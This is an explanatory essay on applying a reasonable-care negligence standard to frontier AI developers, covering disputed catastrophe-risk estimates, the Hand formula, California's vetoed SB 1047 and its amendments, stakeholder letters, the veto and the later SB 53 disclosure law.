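# Reasonable-care liability for AI developers: leaving disputed risk judgments to the courts

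## What reasonable care means and why AI risk is disputed

Under reasonable-care liability, anyone who carries on a dangerous activity must take the precautions that a reasonable person or firm would take in the same situation. The law does not list all of these precautions in advance. If someone is harmed, a court decides whether the care taken was good enough. Much of tort law, which lets people sue for compensation when another's wrongful act harms them, already works this way. Drivers, surgeons and chemical companies all owe reasonable care, though no statute spells out everything it requires of them. California's SB 1047, which the state legislature passed and the governor vetoed in 2024, is the best-known attempt to write the same standard into a statute for the companies that build the most capable AI systems.

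A reasonable-care statute appeals to legislators because they can pass it without estimating the probability of an AI catastrophe. Drafting detailed safety rules requires a view of how large the danger is, because precautions that make sense against a likely disaster are absurd against a far-fetched one. There is no agreed view for advanced AI. Credible experts answering much the same question give probabilities of catastrophe that differ by a factor of ten, and in one careful study by a factor of more than a hundred. A reasonable-care statute may avoid this dispute, or it may only move it to a courtroom several years later.

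### How far apart the estimates are

A large 2023 survey asked AI researchers how likely future AI advances were to cause human extinction or "similarly permanent and severe disempowerment of the human species". The 1,321 answers had a median of 5% and a mean of 16.2%, and the middle 90% ranged from 0% to 70% (Kauk, 2026, *Large language models put existential risk from artificial intelligence at 10%*). Some critics object to the whole exercise, saying that speculative scenarios draw attention away from harms AI already causes, such as discrimination and loss of privacy (Scientific American, *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks*).

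*Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (Saeri, Graham and colleagues, 2026) reports a Delphi study from late 2025, a survey in several rounds in which participants see one another's reasons and may revise their answers. The 272 experts counted an outcome as catastrophic if, for example, it killed more than a million people or cost more than $100 billion. For AI systems with dangerous capabilities, such as skill at cyberattack or weapons development, their mean estimate of the chance of a catastrophe by 2030 was 21.5%, or 12% if companies and governments made pragmatic, cost-effective efforts at prevention. Saeri and colleagues note that forecasting tournaments had produced figures of 0.01% to 0.35% for the same year. Different definitions of catastrophe explain part of that gap, since one tournament set its threshold at about 800 million deaths, but it is unclear how much.

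The newest survey kept the definition fixed and varied the speed of AI progress instead. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI*, which covers forecasts from May and June 2026, reports that the median expert put the chance that AI kills more than 10% of humanity by 2100 at 2% if progress is slow and 10% if it is rapid. For 2030, the figures were 0.08% and 1%. Forecasters disagreed far less about smaller disasters. The median expert put the chance of an AI-driven event that causes at least 50 deaths or $100 billion in damage by 2050 at 62%, and the median superforecaster, a person with an outstanding record in forecasting contests, put it at 70%. A court is much more likely to face a disaster of that size than the end of civilisation, so a typical lawsuit would involve less disagreement than the widest gaps in the surveys suggest.

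Eight weeks of discussion did little to bring the two camps together in a study the Forecasting Research Institute ran in the spring of 2023. Eleven people who were worried about AI and eleven sceptics, most of them superforecasters, read, argued and made forecasts. The worried group's median estimate of the chance of an AI-caused existential catastrophe by 2100 fell from 25% to 20%, while the sceptics' rose from 0.10% to 0.12%. Misunderstanding does not seem to explain the lasting disagreement, since each side could summarise the other's case well. Waiting a few years would not help much either. One of the best test questions the participants could devise was whether evaluators would find certain dangerous capabilities by 2030, and learning the answer would on average close about 5% of the gap.

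Track records don't show which group judges AI risk better, either. In the 2022 Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, an earlier contest with 169 participants, superforecasters' and specialists' estimates of AI risk already differed roughly tenfold. After 38 of the tournament's short-run questions had resolved, the Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* found no correlation between participants' accuracy and their long-run risk estimates. Both groups had underestimated AI progress. AI systems achieved gold-medal performance at the 2025 International Mathematical Olympiad, to which specialists had given an 8.6% chance and superforecasters 2.3%. A legislator would therefore have little evidence for deciding which group is more reliable.

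### What an injured person has to prove

Negligence is liability for harm caused by a failure to take reasonable care. Ramakrishnan, in *Tort Law at the Frontier of Artificial Intelligence* (2026), calls it the only kind of tort liability that clearly applies to AI developers under existing American law. The alternative scholars most often propose is strict liability, which makes a defendant pay for the harm it causes no matter how much care it took.

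A negligence claim has four parts. A hypothetical case from *Tort Law and Frontier AI Governance* (van der Merwe, Ramakrishnan and Anderljung, 2024) helps to show them. Researchers at a company test a new model by prompting it to write a sophisticated computer worm. The worm escapes the test environment, spreads to millions of machines and destroys property. One of the owners sues.

The owner must show that the company owed a *duty* of care. This is usually easy for physical injury and property damage, because everyone owes such a duty to people their activities foreseeably endanger. A duty is harder to show for purely financial or emotional harm. Ramakrishnan gives the example of an AI sales agent that malfunctions and defrauds a customer, who would probably have no negligence claim under present doctrine even if the developer was careless.

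The next element is *breach*, which means that the defendant took less care than the law required. Creating a risk is not enough. Fathom, an advocacy group that favours independent expert verification of AI, gives the example of driving at night, which is always somewhat risky but becomes negligent only when the driver does something unreasonable, such as speeding down a winding residential road. In the case of the escaped worm, the two sides would argue about how secure the test environment was, what a better one would have cost, and whether the company had reason to expect that a worm might get out.

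The owner must also prove *causation*, that the lack of care led to the loss. That link is easy to trace in this case. It may be hard to trace in others. If a criminal uses an AI system to steal someone's bank password, for example, the victim may never learn that AI was involved. A criminal's involvement also makes a claim harder to win, because courts often excuse a defendant when someone else's misuse was unforeseeable. But van der Merwe and colleagues point out that public warnings from researchers and from the companies themselves tend to make misuse look foreseeable. An expert's warning can therefore help a plaintiff argue that misuse was foreseeable, even if the jury thinks the expert's probability estimates are far too high.

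Lastly, there must be *damage*, an actual loss of a kind the law compensates. An ordinary negligence suit therefore comes only after harm has occurred. If a company takes a reckless risk and no such loss results, there is no injured plaintiff to sue it.

In an American civil case, the plaintiff must usually prove each part of the claim by a preponderance of the evidence, which means showing that it is more likely true than not. To establish a lack of reasonable care, the plaintiff must therefore show that the company more likely than not neglected precautions it should have taken. The plaintiff need not show that a disaster was more likely than not when the company made its decision, because even a one-in-a-thousand danger can call for precautions.

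The judge rules on duty, decides which expert witnesses the jury may hear, and can end the case if no reasonable jury could find for the plaintiff. The jury then normally decides breach, causation and the amount of damages. A judge can use the ruling on duty to keep a whole class of claims away from juries. For example, courts have held that car dealers have no duty to check whether their customers hold valid driving licences, even though it is foreseeable that some unlicensed buyers will crash. A judge who took the same view of some form of AI misuse would reject claims based on it before a jury heard any estimate of the risk.

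### The Hand formula and the break-even point

The best-known attempt to make "reasonable" precise comes from the American judge Learned Hand, in *United States v. Carroll Towing Co.*, a 1947 case about a barge that broke loose in New York harbour. On the Hand formula, omitting a precaution is negligent if

B < P × L

where B is the cost, or burden, of the precaution, P the probability of the harm and L the size of the loss. Few precautions remove a danger altogether, so P has to stand for the amount by which the precaution lowers the probability. *Operational Agency* (2026) carries the formula over to AI by counting as B the cost and effort of safeguards such as content filters and human oversight.

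Courts often reason less formally than this. *The AI Criminal Mastermind* (2026) notes that scholars debate defining negligence by formula, and *The AI Liability Puzzle and A Fund-Based Work-Around* (2019) says the more widespread test is how a reasonably prudent person would have acted in the defendant's position. Jurors generally hear something close to this second version. Under either description, courts weigh likelihood, severity and burden, among other things, and they did so before 1947 as well. *Catastrophic Liability* (Kierans, Rittichier and colleagues, 2025) cites a 1932 ruling against the operator of a tugboat that had no working radio receiver. Going without one was common practice at the time, but a receiver cost little compared with the cargo lost without it.

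The formula shows how much of the expert dispute a court has to settle. Suppose a developer could spend $60 million on extra testing and security before releasing a model, to reduce the risk of a cyberattack that would do $20 billion of damage. One expert thinks the precaution would cut the probability of the attack by 1 percentage point. On that view it is worth $200 million (0.01 × $20 billion), and leaving it out is negligent. Another expert thinks the cut is only 0.01 percentage points, which makes the precaution worth $2 million and a waste of money. The precaution breaks even at a cut of 0.3 percentage points ($60 million ÷ $20 billion). Although the two estimates differ by a factor of 100, the jury only has to decide whether the true figure is above or below that threshold.

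For many precautions even that is unnecessary. Both experts would approve of any measure that costs less than $2 million and has the same effect, and both would reject one that costs more than $200 million. Their disagreement changes the verdict only when the cost falls between those amounts. A larger loss also lowers the probability needed to justify a precaution. If the attack would do $2 trillion of damage, the $60 million precaution breaks even at 0.003%, and the sceptical expert's own estimate is high enough to require it. One of the sceptics in the 2023 experiment similarly wrote that a 1% chance and a 25% chance of 60% of humanity dying call for the same policy.

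So the dispute shrinks but does not disappear. In the original example, the two experts are on opposite sides of the line, and twelve jurors have to choose between them, or find their own position, on a question that forecasters could not resolve in eight weeks of argument. The jurors will also know that the attack happened, which may lead them to judge it more foreseeable than they would have beforehand, a tendency called hindsight bias.

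A juror's verdict can also depend on how they handle their own uncertainty about which expert is right. Suppose a juror gives the worried expert a 40% chance of being right and the sceptic 60%. Averaged over the two, the precaution is worth about $81 million, more than it costs, so a prudent firm with the same doubts would have paid for it. But if the juror requires the plaintiff to prove that the true figure is above the break-even point of 0.3%, the plaintiff loses, because the juror thinks it is probably lower. The two methods give opposite verdicts whenever the juror's confidence in the worried expert is between about 29% and 50%. Averaging seems the better reading of the formula, since reasonable people insure against things they think improbable. But an instruction to ask what a reasonably careful company would have done leaves jurors free to use either method.

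The survey figures do not supply P, because they concern the total danger from everybody's AI, while a court needs the effect of one precaution by one company. Somebody who puts the chance of catastrophe at 20% may think a given safeguard useless, even if a sceptic thinks it well worth having. The drop from 21.5% to 12% in the Delphi study is closer to what a court needs, but it reflects the combined efforts of all companies and governments, and Saeri and colleagues acknowledge that their experts may have pictured quite different measures.

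*Operational Agency* proposes another source, the risk assessments that an AI system itself produces, which a plaintiff could obtain as evidence. This might work for a specific action by a specific system, but it looks unpromising for the broad questions. When Kauk put the 2023 survey question to 241 language models, their median answer was 10%, and the middle 90% of answers fell between 3.5% and 15.8%. Kauk thinks these answers are unlikely to be independent judgments and more plausibly reflect an average of what people have written. A court that relied on such a figure might be using the human experts' opinions again, without seeing how much the experts disagree.

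### Who makes the judgment

Somebody has to decide how much risk justifies how much precaution, and there are four places in which the law can put that decision.

A legislature can make the judgment about risk in the statute. The European Union's AI Act does this in part by presuming that a general-purpose model has high-impact capabilities, and so poses systemic risk, if its training took more than 10²⁵ arithmetic operations. This threshold is clear and easy to check, but it commits the legislature to a view about which models are dangerous.

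It can give the task to an *agency*, whose officials set safety standards, inspect companies or grant licences, and can revise their view as evidence comes in. Or it can rely on an *auditor*, a private expert body that checks a developer's precautions against a standard. Aviation already combines the two, since outsiders validate flight software and the authorities can check records.

The remaining place to judge the risk is a court, which looks at one developer's conduct in one set of circumstances. Deferring the risk judgment means leaving it to the courts. Van der Merwe and colleagues see advantages in this, because judges and juries can fit their decision to the facts, and nobody has to keep updating a rulebook for a technology that changes every few months. They also think that, if forced to choose between regulation and tort law, governments should probably choose regulation, partly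 because a lawsuit can take years and most claims settle without a ruling that could guide anyone else. Fathom objects that people with no expertise would have to decide whether a company chose sensible tests a decade earlier, in a field that had since changed.

Courts usually treat breach of a safety statute as strong evidence of negligence, and they give considerable weight to industry standards. If a legislature leaves every risk judgment to the courts, they therefore lack the statutory and agency standards they would otherwise rely on. They are left with expert testimony and the industry's own practices. The tugboat ruling shows that a court may find those practices inadequate, but a jury would need some confidence to reach that conclusion about frontier AI.

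Whichever place the legislature chooses, the developer judges first. It decides what to test for, how long to test and whether to release the model, usually with information that nobody outside the company has. Kierans and colleagues observe that the companies themselves, or evaluators under contract to test the finished product, do most of the safety checking. Ramakrishnan defends negligence law but concludes from this dependence on developers that regulators or neutral experts must have the power to make sure companies investigate the risks properly. In the example above, a manager has to use the company's own estimate of the danger to decide whether to spend the $60 million, perhaps years before a jury hears about the 0.3%.

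## SB 1047: what the bill required and how its standard changed

SB 1047 would have made that manager put the company's safety plan in writing before training began, and let the state's Attorney General challenge the plan in court. Senator Scott Wiener, a San Francisco Democrat, introduced the bill in February 2024. That August, the Assembly passed it 49 to 15 (Office of Senator Scott Wiener, *Senator Wiener’s Landmark AI Bill Passes Assembly*), and the Senate gave it final approval 29 to 9 (Office of Senator Scott Wiener, *Senator Wiener’s Landmark AI Bill Heads to the Governor*). Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed the bill on 29 September, so no court ever applied it. The enrolled text, the version both houses approved, is the California Legislature's *Safe and Secure Innovation for Frontier Artificial Intelligence Models Act* (2024).

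### Which models and which harms

A model counted as a "covered model" if its training took more than 10²⁶ arithmetic operations and the computing power cost more than $100 million at market prices. A company could also become responsible for a new covered model by fine-tuning (further training) an existing one, using at least 3 × 10²⁵ operations at a cost of more than $10 million. From 2027 a state body, the Government Operations Agency, could change the computing thresholds but not the dollar amounts, which would rise only with inflation.

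When Wiener introduced the bill, the largest models were thought to have used only about 10²⁵ operations. The Senate Judiciary Committee's *Safe and Secure Innovation for Frontier Artificial Intelligence Systems Act* (2024), an analysis of an early draft, gives his reason for setting the threshold higher: tests of existing models had found warning signs but no hazardous capabilities, so it seemed prudent to start testing once models became substantially larger. Assembly staff were less sure where the danger would begin. In the Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *Safe and Secure Innovation for Frontier Artificial Intelligence Models Act* (2024), which covers the June draft, they wrote that it was possible but unlikely that GPT-4, then OpenAI's leading model, could cause the kind of disaster the bill was meant to prevent, and that models trained with 10²⁶ operations might turn out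 to be "completely harmless".

The bill defined a "critical harm" as any of four kinds of harm that a covered model caused or "materially enabled". The first was the creation or use of a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon that caused mass casualties. The second was mass casualties or at least $500 million of damage from cyberattacks on critical infrastructure that the model carried out or gave precise instructions for. The third was harm on the same scale from a model acting with little human oversight, in a way that would be a crime, such as one requiring intent or gross negligence, if a person did it. The fourth was any other grave harm of comparable severity. The bill set no numerical threshold for "mass casualties".

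They also excluded some harms. A developer would not be held responsible for harm done with information that an ordinary person could reasonably find elsewhere, or for harm done by a larger piece of software to which its model had contributed nothing material. A court would therefore look at how much the model added to an existing danger, which is close to what courts ask about one company's precautions when they apply the Hand formula.

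### What a developer had to do

Before training a covered model, the developer had to protect it against theft and misuse, build the ability to shut it down, and adopt a safety and security protocol. The protocol had to describe precautions that, if they worked, would satisfy the developer's duty of reasonable care to avoid producing a model that posed an unreasonable risk of critical harm. It also had to set out a testing procedure in enough detail for an outsider to check whether the developer had followed its plan. The developer had to publish a redacted copy and show the full version to the Attorney General on request. Legislators left the choice of tests and safeguards to the developer.

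Before release, the developer had to assess whether the model was reasonably capable of causing or materially enabling a critical harm, and keep records that would let others repeat the tests. It had to take reasonable care to install appropriate safeguards and to make sure people could trace the model's actions back to it. From 2026, an independent auditor would check compliance every year. A senior executive would also sign an annual statement assessing the risk that the protocol might be inadequate even if everyone followed it. This assessment could matter a great deal in a later lawsuit, because it would record the company's own view of the danger before the outcome was known.

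Section 22603(c) went further than a duty of care. It prohibited a developer from releasing a covered model, or using it for anything beyond training, evaluation and legal compliance, "if there is an unreasonable risk" that the model would cause or materially enable a critical harm. This prohibition depended on how dangerous the model was rather than on how carefully the developer had acted. On a literal reading, a developer that ran every sensible test but missed a dangerous capability could have violated the section by releasing the model. A court might have avoided that result by judging the risk on what the developer could have known at the time, but the text did not require it to.

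The *SB 1047 Section-By-Section Summary*, an explanatory document on the amended bill, defines "unreasonable risk" as a risk "that a reasonable person would not find reasonable" and calls the standard extremely common. This definition is circular, and legislators set no numerical threshold, so whoever applied the law would have had to decide which risks were unreasonable.

For reasonable care the text offered more help. Section 22606(b) listed four considerations that were "relevant but not conclusive":

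- the quality of the developer's safety and security protocol
- how faithfully the developer implemented and followed it
- whether the protocol, in quality and implementation, was inferior, comparable or superior to those of developers of comparably powerful models
- the quality and rigour with which the developer investigated, documented, evaluated and managed the risks of critical harm

The comparison with other developers is the most useful of these to a court that cannot settle the expert dispute. A jury that cannot tell whether the chance of a disaster was 1% or 0.01% can still see that one company spent a week testing whether its model could help with bioweapons while its competitors spent two months. But the comparison depends on how careful the competitors are. Only a handful of companies could afford such models in 2024, and if all of them had cut their testing to keep up with one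 another, each protocol would have looked comparable to the rest. The words "not conclusive" would have let a court find the whole industry careless, as in the 1932 tugboat case. But the court would have needed its own view of how likely the harm was and how much a better precaution would have cost, and neither is among the four considerations.

### When the state could sue

Only the Attorney General could sue a developer for breaking these rules. The bill did not change existing remedies, so injured people could still bring any claims they had under ordinary tort law.

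The main penalty applied to a violation that caused death, bodily harm, property damage or theft, or that posed an imminent risk or threat to public safety. For a first violation, it could reach 10% of the cost of the computing power used to train the model, and for a later one, 30%. For a model trained with $100 million of computing power, at the bill's threshold for coverage, the limits would be $10 million and $30 million. The first limit is 2% of $500 million, the smallest financial loss that counted as a critical harm. The Attorney General could also seek damages, which would have been the larger threat after a catastrophe, and punitive damages, which go beyond compensation to punish or deter.

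The enrolled text of SB 1047 does not support the common description that the state could sue only after a disaster or just before one. Brookings' *Misrepresentations of California’s AI safety bill* (2024), an article written mainly to correct errors by the bill's critics, states that the Attorney General could act only once critical harm "is imminent or has already occurred". But the main penalty did not require critical harm, because any bodily injury or property damage caused by a violation was enough. More importantly, the text listed injunctions, which are court orders to do something or stop doing it, as a separate remedy with no such condition.

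According to the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection, the June draft required harm or imminent risk for remedies such as damages and shutdown orders, but let the Attorney General seek penalties without it. The final amendments, in August, required it for penalties but not for injunctions.

The power to seek an injunction was narrower in practice than the bill's text suggests. Nathan Calvin, a lawyer at the Center for AI Safety Action Fund, one of the bill's sponsors, explains in *SB 1047 August 15 Author Amendments Overview* that California courts grant injunctions only against wrongful acts that threaten irreparable injury, a bar he describes as high but reachable. So the Attorney General could have asked a judge to stop the release of a model whose developer had skipped the tests in its protocol, but would have had to show that the release threatened such injury. The expert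 dispute would have been hardest to resolve in a case like this. The judge would not have been judging with hindsight, but would have had to choose between forecasts with no accident to examine.

It is less certain who would have decided the other claims. Juries traditionally decide claims for damages, and judges decide whether to grant injunctions. Civil penalties fall between the two. In *Nationwide Biweekly Administration v. Superior Court* (2020), the California Supreme Court held that a judge tries government suits for penalties and injunctions under the state's unfair competition and false advertising laws, partly because applying such broad standards requires a judge's experience and flexibility. "Unreasonable risk" is at least as broad, which suggests that a judge would decide penalties under SB 1047 too. But juries routinely apply the reasonable care standard, and the court was ruling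 on two particular statutes. Early drafts of SB 1047 instructed a new state office to propose model jury instructions, so the drafters evidently expected juries in some cases. The final version dropped both the office and that requirement. A jury would probably have decided damages and a judge injunctions, with a preliminary dispute over who should decide the penalties.

### From "reasonable assurance" to "reasonable care"

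The standard changed twice while the bill was before the legislature. The draft that the Senate Judiciary Committee considered in April required a developer to determine whether it could "reasonably exclude the possibility" that its model had a hazardous capability or might come close to having one. If it could not, it had to adopt a set of safeguards, and it could not begin training while an unreasonable risk remained. The draft also required executives to certify the company's conclusion under penalty of perjury.

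By June the bill's central requirement was a protocol that gave "reasonable assurance" that the company would not produce a model posing an unreasonable risk. Opponents said this amounted to demanding proof of safety, and a group of researchers at Caltech called that level of confidence "virtually impossible". But the draft stated that reasonable assurance did not mean full or practical certainty, as Brookings points out. Wiener still replaced the phrase with "reasonable care" in amendments announced on 15 August. Calvin says the change was made because models can behave in unexpected ways, so developers cannot foresee every harm, and because reasonable care is the most common standard in existing tort law.

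The new wording changed what a developer had to do when nobody could tell whether a model was dangerous. Under the June draft, a developer whose best available tests were inconclusive could not have offered the required assurance, so it would have had to hold the model back or find better tests. Under the August wording, running those tests and acting sensibly on the results might have been enough. The amendment therefore shifted some of the burden of scientific uncertainty from the developer to the public, though section 22603(c) still prohibited the release of a model that posed an unreasonable risk. Brookings similarly expects less rigour in safety but more legal certainty, because courts have applied reasonable care for hundreds of years.

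The same amendments dropped the proposed Frontier Model Division, a new office that would have overseen developers, and gave its most important tasks to the Government Operations Agency. They also removed the penalty of perjury, limited the main penalty to cases of harm or imminent risk, and added the four considerations. *All Eyes on Sacramento* (Kohler 2024) reports that some advocates of regulation saw the amended bill as a watered-down compromise. The legal scholar Gabriel Weil objected instead that the bill should have imposed strict liability.

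### Anthropic's case for leaving the judgment until later

Several of these changes followed a letter of 23 July from Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models. The letter contains the fullest argument in the debate for deferring the judgment about risk. Anthropic (2024) opposed the bill as it then stood and offered to support it if legislators adopted a long list of amendments.

In its letter, Anthropic objected mainly to pre-harm enforcement, in which the state sues over inadequate precautions before anyone has suffered harm. Anthropic argued that this could make sense in a mature industry, but that in AI safety "best practices are the subject of original scientific research". As evidence, the company said its executives had spent months drafting a safety policy and found many ambiguities the first time they applied it to a product launch. Anthropic saw a substantial risk that the bill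 and the state agencies would "simply be wrong about what is actually effective" against catastrophes. Detailed rules written too early might also lock the industry into poor practices.

Anthropic proposed requiring developers to publish a protocol but letting them decide what was in it. Before any harm occurred, the state would mostly make sure that companies published their plans, carried them out and told the truth about them. It could also step in to prevent an imminent catastrophe. If a catastrophe happened and a protocol that fell short of best practices had materially contributed to it, the developer would share liability, even if someone else had misused the model. Anthropic reasoned that a laptop manufacturer should not be liable when a terrorist uses one of its laptops to plan an attack, because it has no realistic way to prevent that. AI developers, it argued, can train their systems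 to refuse, so they have a duty to investigate catastrophic misuse and take reasonable measures against it.

According to the letter, this approach should appeal to honest sceptics, who could choose not to guard against dangers they did not believe in, "though they do so at their own peril". The political attraction of deferral is clearest here, because legislators need not decide whether the worried experts or the sceptics are right. Each company acts on its own beliefs and pays if they turn out to be wrong.

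The peril in that sentence would extend beyond the sceptics. If a company that thinks bioweapons misuse is far-fetched leaves out a safeguard and is mistaken, most of the loss falls on the people who die or fall ill. Liability passes the cost back to the company only if somebody can prove the case and the company can pay, and few companies could pay for a disaster with mass casualties. The proposal also depends on best practices having emerged by the time of the trial, which Anthropic expected to happen as companies published their protocols and learned from experience. If the catastrophe came first, a court would face the same unsettled science that Anthropic thought made state agencies unreliable.

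Anthropic also took a position on the risk, predicting in the same letter a "strong likelihood" that AI systems would be capable of catastrophic harm in the near future. As a developer, it had a commercial interest in flexible rules, although its proposal would have made its own liability clearer and perhaps greater.

Legislators accepted part of the proposal. In a letter to Newsom on 21 August, Anthropic (2024) described the amended bill as about halfway between the original and its own version, and judged that the benefits "likely outweigh its costs", though it was not certain. The company noted that the Attorney General could still seek injunctions before any harm occurred. It also worried about the audits. An auditor would have to check compliance with every requirement, including the reasonable-care requirements, and the Government Operations Agency would write binding rules for auditors.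 Someone other than a court would therefore have assessed each year whether the developer was being careful enough. That assessment would not have bound the developer, which could reject the auditor's recommendations, but it could well have become evidence in a later case.

### Did the bill take a side on the risk?

Supporters could fairly say that SB 1047 did not require anyone to accept a particular probability of disaster. In the opening findings of the California Legislature's text, legislators stated only that uncontrolled AI development "may also have the potential" to create new threats, including weapons of mass destruction. The bill set general duties and let companies choose how to meet them. Yoshua Bengio, a Turing Award-winning AI researcher, called it "a bare minimum for effective regulation". Kohler reports that Bengio liked the bill partly because it relied on companies' own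 protocols and did not dictate how they should design or test their models. If developers already owed reasonable care under tort law, as Brookings and the bill's sponsors maintained, then legislators were mainly clarifying an existing duty.

Legislators arguably had to believe something about the risk to decide which developers to cover. No legislature would order annual audits of models it thought harmless. The bill also required the Government Operations Agency, when updating the computing thresholds, to make sure they applied to models posing a "significant risk" of critical harm, which implies that such models exist. Kohler lists the possibility of catastrophic risk from frontier models, the most capable ones, first among the premises on which the two sides disagreed.

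Both points are right, and the disagreement is about how much the bill assumed. Suppose that the protocol, tests and audits cost a developer $5 million a year. They would pay for themselves if they lowered the yearly probability of a disaster doing $500 million of damage by 1 percentage point. For a $20 billion disaster, a cut of 0.025 points would be enough. To vote for the bill, a legislator had to think that the actual reduction would probably be above some such minimum. A convinced sceptic would reject that assumption, but it is much weaker than any of the survey estimates. Many people who think extinction very unlikely could accept it, since even the median superforecaster thinks a smaller AI disaster is more likely than not by 2050.

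The enrolled bill assumed more than Anthropic's proposal would have. Even a sceptical company could not just accept the risk of liability and do nothing, because the bill required it to assess its model for dangerous capabilities, take reasonable care over safeguards and pay an auditor. Legislators left the courts to decide how much precaution was needed, but they decided that the largest models needed some.

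### What the opponents said

Much of the opposition concerned liability for what other people do with a model. Fei-Fei Li, a Stanford computer scientist, objected in *Fortune* that developers cannot "predict every possible use of their model" and would pull back and act defensively (Li, 2024). She also expected the shutdown requirement to "devastate the open-source community", the programmers who build on models that companies release for anyone to download and modify. Bengio (2024) disagreed with her in *California’s AI safety bill will protect consumers and innovation*. Marcus replied in *Dear Fei-Fei* that the bill was about a few very serious harms and required only reasonable safeguards against them.

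When Li wrote on 6 August, before the last amendments, the bill left some doubt about whether a developer had to be able to shut down copies that other people had downloaded. The final text settled this by limiting the requirement to models under the developer's control. Her wider worry about open release was better founded. Brookings acknowledges that the bill would discourage open release if a jury thought it careless to release a dangerous model without restrictions. It also notes that a determined person could strip the safeguards from the leading open models of the time in 45 minutes for less than $2.50. A developer who published such a model would find it hard to argue that the misuse was unforeseeable. Ordinary negligence law might well have led to the same result, in which case the bill would have made an existing liability more visible.

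The California Chamber of Commerce, the state's main business lobby, made a related argument. CalChamber's *Risk-Based Regulatory Framework Permits Safe Innovation of AI* compares AI developers to engine designers who must guarantee that nobody will ever build a dangerous car around their engine. The comparison overstates the duty, since the enrolled text required no guarantee and made nobody automatically liable. CalChamber had a stronger argument when it called reasonable care vague. For speculative risks from chemical, biological or nuclear weapons, it argued, "it was unclear in what scenario it might ever be reasonable to move forward" if the developer could not rule out misuse completely. A lawyer could answer that negligence law never requires eliminating risk. But the Hand formula calls for very large precautions when the possible loss is enormous, even at low probabilities, and the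 bill did not indicate where they could stop. Economists have studied how firms respond to standards this unclear, and over-caution is only one possible response.

Andreessen Horowitz, a venture capital firm with large investments in AI, campaigned against the bill throughout. According to SC Media, its partner Martin Casado said the August amendments "are window dressing" and did not address the real criticisms. Under the enrolled text, a company that spent less than $10 million on fine-tuning was not a developer and had none of a developer's duties, so the firm's claim that "the bill applies to the fine-tuning of models, regardless of training costs" is wrong for that text. SC Media also quotes a critic who asked of the new reasonable-care standard, "Who evaluates this? A government board?" Auditors would have evaluated it first, and a court would have made the final decision.

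OpenAI hardly discussed the standard of care. In its letter of 21 August, OpenAI (2024) supported the goal of safe development but wanted federal rules "rather than a patchwork of state laws", because it considered weapons risks a matter of national security. It also warned that the bill would "slow the pace of innovation" and drive engineers out of California. Silicon Republic's *OpenAI says California AI safety bill will slow innovation* (2024) reports Wiener's reply that the company "doesn't criticise a single provision of the bill".

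The disputed evidence mattered most to a group of House Democrats from California. In a letter of 7 August published by the House Science Committee (2024), Representative Zoe Lofgren wrote that the science of AI safety was "still in its infancy" and that developers had no standardised tests for whether a model could cause a critical harm. She objected that the bill concentrated on "hypothetical existential risks" at the expense of demonstrable ones such as discrimination and misinformation. Eight members sent Newsom a similar letter on 15 August. After the amendments, Lofgren and Eshoo (2024) welcomed the improvements but still found "simply a lack of evidentiary basis" for such a restrictive law. They cited disagreement among AI safety researchers, even over definitions, as a reason not to legislate.

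In *Response to Your Letter Regarding California Senate Bill 1047*, Wiener (2024) rejected the word "hypothetical" for the risks that concerned him, which were new pathogens and attacks on the electricity grid. He told Lofgren that the leading developers themselves acknowledged such risks, and that other California bills already dealt with deepfakes and discrimination. On the immaturity of the science, he argued that if legislators waited for standards to become completely clear, "the result will be to never enact any legislation at all". He said that referring to industry best practices and federal guidance would let the law develop along with the field.

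Lofgren and Wiener drew opposite conclusions from the same uncertainty. Lofgren's argument is strong against detailed technical rules, which might require useless tests. It is weaker against a duty of reasonable care, because a court can consider the state of the science and excuse a company for not running a test that did not exist. But without agreed tests, the court also has less to measure the company against. A flexible standard lets the legislature act before the evidence is in, but it gives developers little guidance until then.

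### The veto

In his veto message, Newsom (2024) agreed with Wiener that "we cannot afford to wait for a major catastrophe to occur" and disagreed with those who saw no problem to solve. But he objected to the bill's choice of models. He wrote that a law confined to the largest and most expensive ones could give the public "a false sense of security", because smaller, specialised models might prove equally dangerous or more so. The bill also took no account of whether a system was used in a high-risk setting or for critical decisions. He would not accept a solution "not informed by an empirical trajectory analysis of AI systems and capabilities", by which he seems to have meant a study of how fast the systems were improving and what they might soon be able to do.

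Newsom did not mention reasonable care, and most of his criticisms would apply equally to a bill with a different standard. They were directed at the coverage threshold, the part of SB 1047 in which legislators had relied on their own judgment of risk. Legislators had left everything else to the courts, but they still faced an argument about evidence.

His request for empirical analysis made sense for the threshold, since researchers can measure whether smaller models are catching up with larger ones. It was less promising for settling how likely a catastrophe is. In the Forecasting Research Institute's 2023 experiment, even one of the best test questions was expected to narrow the disagreement only slightly. A legislature that waited for the experts to agree might wait a very long time. Meanwhile, developers would remain subject to ordinary negligence law, with no duty to publish a protocol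 or hire an auditor.

In *Senator Wiener Responds to Governor Newsom Vetoing Landmark AI Bill*, Wiener called any suggestion that the bill lacked an empirical basis "patently absurd" and complained that the governor's office had not raised its criticisms while the bill could still be amended. Lofgren welcomed the veto. On the day of the veto, Newsom announced a working group, including Li, to study the capabilities and risks of frontier models. A year later, he signed SB 53, a narrower bill by Wiener.

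## Liability bills and laws since the veto

SB 53 kept SB 1047's requirement that developers publish a safety plan but left out the duty of reasonable care. Legislators elsewhere have since tried other arrangements, which differ mainly in who judges whether a developer has taken enough precaution, whether that judgment comes before or after harm, and whether injured people can still bring ordinary tort claims. By December 2026, the American laws aimed at catastrophic risk relied on disclosure and audits. Proposals to widen or narrow a developer's liability for a catastrophe were still bills or drafts.

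### California and New York settle for disclosure

SB 53 took effect on 1 January 2026. Most of its duties fall on companies with more than $500 million in yearly revenue that have trained a model using more than 10²⁶ operations. These companies must publish and follow a framework describing how they test for catastrophic risks and guard against them. They must also report serious safety incidents to the state, normally within 15 days. The law covers risks of more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion of damage, from causes such as biological weapons and cyberattacks.

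The act's opening findings describe the care developers should take, but findings create no duty, and no operative section requires reasonable care. A company that published a modest framework and followed it would comply. The Attorney General can seek a penalty of up to $1 million for a violation, such as a company's failure to follow its own framework. Under SB 1047, a first violation involving even the cheapest covered model could have led to a $10 million penalty.

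Under SB 53, the developer judges the risk before release, and the state checks that it has published its plan and followed it. Anthropic's July 2024 proposal was similar but would also have made developers share liability for some catastrophes, which SB 53 leaves to ordinary tort law. The published plans may still help plaintiffs, because a jury could hold a company to its own promises or compare its plan with those of its competitors, as SB 1047 would have directed courts to do.

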